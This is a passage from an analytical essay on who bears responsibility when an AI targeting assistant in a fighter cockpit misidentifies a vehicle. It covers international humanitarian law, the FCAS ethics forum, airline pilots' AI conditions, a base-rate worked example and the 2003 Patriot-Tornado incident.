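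Article 36 requires states that have joined the Protocol to determine whether the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but its own directive requires legal reviews. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises is a means or method of warfare. Legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that states should review decision aids that shape how forces apply the law. Her argument is convincing for an assistant that identifies targets, but much less so for one that compares fuel figures.

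Article 57 of the same Protocol also binds the people who use the assistant. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. These duties apply whether or not any rule covers the software. What is feasible depends on the circumstances at the time, so a pilot with four seconds to decide is required to check less than a planner with a day.

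### From 131 questions to a cockpit design

Engineers cannot build directly from a principle such as "appropriate judgement". Airbus and the German research organisation Fraunhofer set up a public forum to turn such principles into design for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). The panel listed in the FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System* includes a writer, a theologian, several security researchers and Airbus's chief architect for the programme, but nobody described as a pilot.

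In a white paper, Airbus engineers identified eight uses of AI: mission planning, target identification, situation awareness, navigation and control, threat assessment, cyber security, operator training and cheaper upkeep. They then tried a checklist of 131 questions that an expert group had written for the EU. According to the FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), they had applied only part of it by April 2021 but found its guidance valuable. They planned to finish the checklist and explore extending it for military use.

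According to the FCAS Forum's record, someone objected at that month's meeting that the checklist applied just as well to Facebook as to a combat aircraft, and that "no 'ethics by design' can be derived from this".

For example, one of the 131 questions is whether the developer continuously surveys users to find out if they understand the AI's decisions. A developer could answer yes after sending pilots a monthly questionnaire. A design requirement would have to say something like "trained pilots who see a target identification for two seconds during a busy simulated mission can name the feature it is based on in nine cases out of ten." Engineers can build a display to meet that requirement, and testers can check whether it does. These numbers are only illustrative, but the checklist doesn't prompt anyone to choose any.

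Participants suggested studying individual uses in detail with the people who would operate the system, including pilots, and then giving engineers the resulting requirements as standards. The first case was the search for the SA-22, an air-defence system mounted on a heavy four-axle truck. Discussion quickly turned to the practical problems that the AI might mistake the truck for a construction vehicle and that an enemy could hide it from a camera under a coloured tarpaulin. Participants proposed combining the images with intercepted signals. The same discussion produced the estimate that pilots have three to five seconds to make a decision.

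Wolfgang Koch, Fraunhofer's lead scientist on the forum, described elements of such a demonstrator in a 2022 conference paper, and the working group met again in March 2023. Published cockpit requirements and results from pilots using the demonstrator are hard to find. The forum therefore developed a better method but did not publicly show that it produces a better design.

The aircraft's future also became uncertain. Dassault and Airbus argued openly for much of 2025 over who should lead work on the fighter, and in February 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz publicly questioned whether Germany needed the same crewed aircraft as France. The method doesn't depend on that aircraft, so an air force could use it for an assistant on a fighter it already flies.

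### What the airline pilots want

Airline pilots have proposed conditions that are easier to test. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a 2025 position paper by the European and international pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA), calls for AI to offer options and never a fixed outcome. The pilot should see how the system selected the options and its confidence level for them, then choose one, if any, and start the action. The pilot should always be able to override any automation that receives the AI's output.

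The assistant can still offer the pilot several options for a diversion, but when the pilot has only four seconds to decide, the choice is reduced to accepting or rejecting one proposal. This formally meets the condition that the pilot be given a choice, but leaves the pilot with nothing to compare the proposal to. The assistant can also still state its confidence as a percentage or a single word, though the pilot can't check in flight whether that confidence is well calibrated.

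The associations' condition that the pilot start every action does not work for the fastest defences, such as flares and automatic recovery from a dive. They were writing about AI, so the condition would allow today's rule-based ground collision avoidance but forbid a learned system that did the same job, even if the learned system saved more pilots. The condition works much better for firing weapons, where McDaniel also insisted on the pilot's consent.

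The pilot still has an override switch, but it can't undo every action. Some weapons accept an abort command after release, while many do not, so the pilot can stop those only before pressing the release button.

The associations also argue that as long as pilots are accountable for decisions made with AI, they must keep a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. By the same reasoning, a pilot who has less control in combat should carry less of the blame, and someone else must carry the rest.

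### A wrong identification in four seconds

Suppose the pilot of a single-seat fighter is hunting SA-22s in a valley where a construction company is building a road. The assistant marks a vehicle and displays "SA-22, 97%". An SA-22 can fire almost at once, so the pilot glances at the image, sees a heavy truck and approves the attack in four seconds. The vehicle is a crane lorry, and the attack kills two workers.

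The 97 per cent figure came from a test with equal numbers of launchers and lorries. The assistant flagged 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the lorries, so about 97 per cent of its flags were right. But the valley contains two launchers and 40 lorries. On average the assistant will flag 1.9 launchers and 1.2 lorries there, so only about 61 per cent of its flags will be right.

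The assistant worked as it did in testing. The mistake was using a figure from one mix of vehicles in a place with a very different mix. Planners who knew about the road could have corrected it that morning, but the pilot could not have done so in four seconds.

| | What they could know or change | Time available | When blame is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | The image, the briefing and the choice to refuse | Four seconds | The crane was plainly visible, or the briefing had warned of lorries |
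| Commander | The road works, and the rule on when pilots may attack | Hours or days | The rule let pilots attack on the assistant's word alone, despite the lorries |
| Developer | Which vehicles the assistant confuses, and how it calculates the figure | Months or years | The company didn't test for lorries, or hid the result |
| Approving authority | The test reports, and whether pilots can catch such errors | Months | It assumed that the pilot would check, and never tested that |

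Probably none of them would be criminally liable. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and the pilot honestly believed the lorry was a launcher. An air force could still discipline a careless pilot.

Command responsibility, in the strict legal sense, makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine does not apply if the pilot committed no crime. The commander's own duty to verify targets is a better basis for holding the commander responsible, because the commander helped plan the attack and had time to ask about the road.

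Developers of American military equipment have strong protection from liability for design defects. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that a supplier is not liable for such a defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the supplier warned of the dangers it knew about. The case concerned a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned when he could not get out through the escape hatch. A developer who reported the confusion with lorries would therefore be fairly safe, and responsibility would shift to the officials who read the report. The White House memorandum shifts it further, since companies may not materially modify such systems in service without the government's knowledge and approval.

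Something similar happened with an older system in March 2003, when an American Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile. Its operators had about a minute to decide, 15 times as long as the pilot in the valley, but did not catch the error. A British inquiry found that they had followed their rules of engagement. It listed those rules among the causes, along with the system's classification criteria, the operators' training and a probable fault in the Tornado's identification equipment.

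### Scapegoat, or the last link in a chain?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The pilot in the valley fits the description well. Blame is fair only if a person had a reasonable chance to know better and to act on that knowledge. The pilot was shown a misleading figure and had four seconds to respond, while everyone else listed in the table had more information and more time. The pilot's press is still the easiest part of the chain to find, because it is the last human act and the aircraft records it.

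Fear of blame can also make the pilot's decisions worse. ECA and IFALPA warn that unclear liability may lead people to protect themselves instead of choosing the best outcome. If a pilot refuses correct advice and loses a wingman, the recording counts against them, but a pilot who follows wrong advice can point to what the assistant displayed. Approving the advice is therefore safer for the pilot's career, which adds to existing automation bias.

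On the other hand, pilots have long acted on identifications they couldn't check. They attack targets an intelligence officer chose days earlier and shoot at aircraft a distant radar controller has declared hostile. Nobody expects them to repeat the analysis. A pilot who stays within orders and uses approved equipment as trained has done their duty, and the commander and the approving authority are responsible for the rest.

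This is the better account of responsibility, because it assigns the most to the people who had the most time. But it works only if somebody has examined the right thing. Investigators can question the radar controller, who is trained and whose errors others in the chain may notice. The assistant that marks targets avoids the Pentagon's senior review because a pilot approves each attack. If the approving authority relies on the pilot as the safeguard, and the pilot relies on the approval, nobody has checked whether the two safeguards together can catch a lorry wrongly marked as a target.

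Prior approval is therefore enough only if the authority has tested pilots and the assistant together, at combat speed and with a realistic mix of vehicles, and an official has accepted responsibility in writing for the resulting error rate. Without such a test, the scapegoat argument is right. With one, the commander would still have to decide whether that error rate is acceptable in a particular valley.

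Investigators also need to know what the pilot saw. If the aircraft stores the pilot's press but not the display, the record shows that the pilot chose to attack a lorry but omits the "97%" on the display. ECA and IFALPA want investigators to be able to reconstruct what the system showed the operator at any moment. The Senate draft's records of target data and logic would supply much of the other information investigators need.

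### When refusing the assistant is the irresponsible choice

Pilots also misidentify targets without an assistant. If one would have prevented some of those errors, the people who left it out to avoid the problems above share responsibility for the resulting deaths. Article 57 gives this view some legal support, since using a tool that helps distinguish a launcher from a lorry may be part of doing everything feasible to verify a target. CSIS argues on military grounds that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from them.

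The military argument shows that waiting has disadvantages, but not that a particular assistant is ready. The humanitarian argument is stronger and can be tested. Suppose pilots misidentify 10 per cent of the vehicles they attack when working alone and 5 per cent when using the assistant. If nothing else changes, refusing the assistant would lead to twice as many wrong attacks as using it.

The number of attacks will probably rise, because an assistant that finds targets faster lets a force attack more of them. If attacks triple while the error rate halves, wrong attacks go from 10 in 100 to 15 in 300, and 50% more people die by mistake. Some of the extra attacks may save lives by destroying launchers sooner, so the higher total doesn't settle whether the air force should use the assistant. That decision belongs to the commander who sets the pace of the attacks, since a pilot sees only one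 vehicle at a time.
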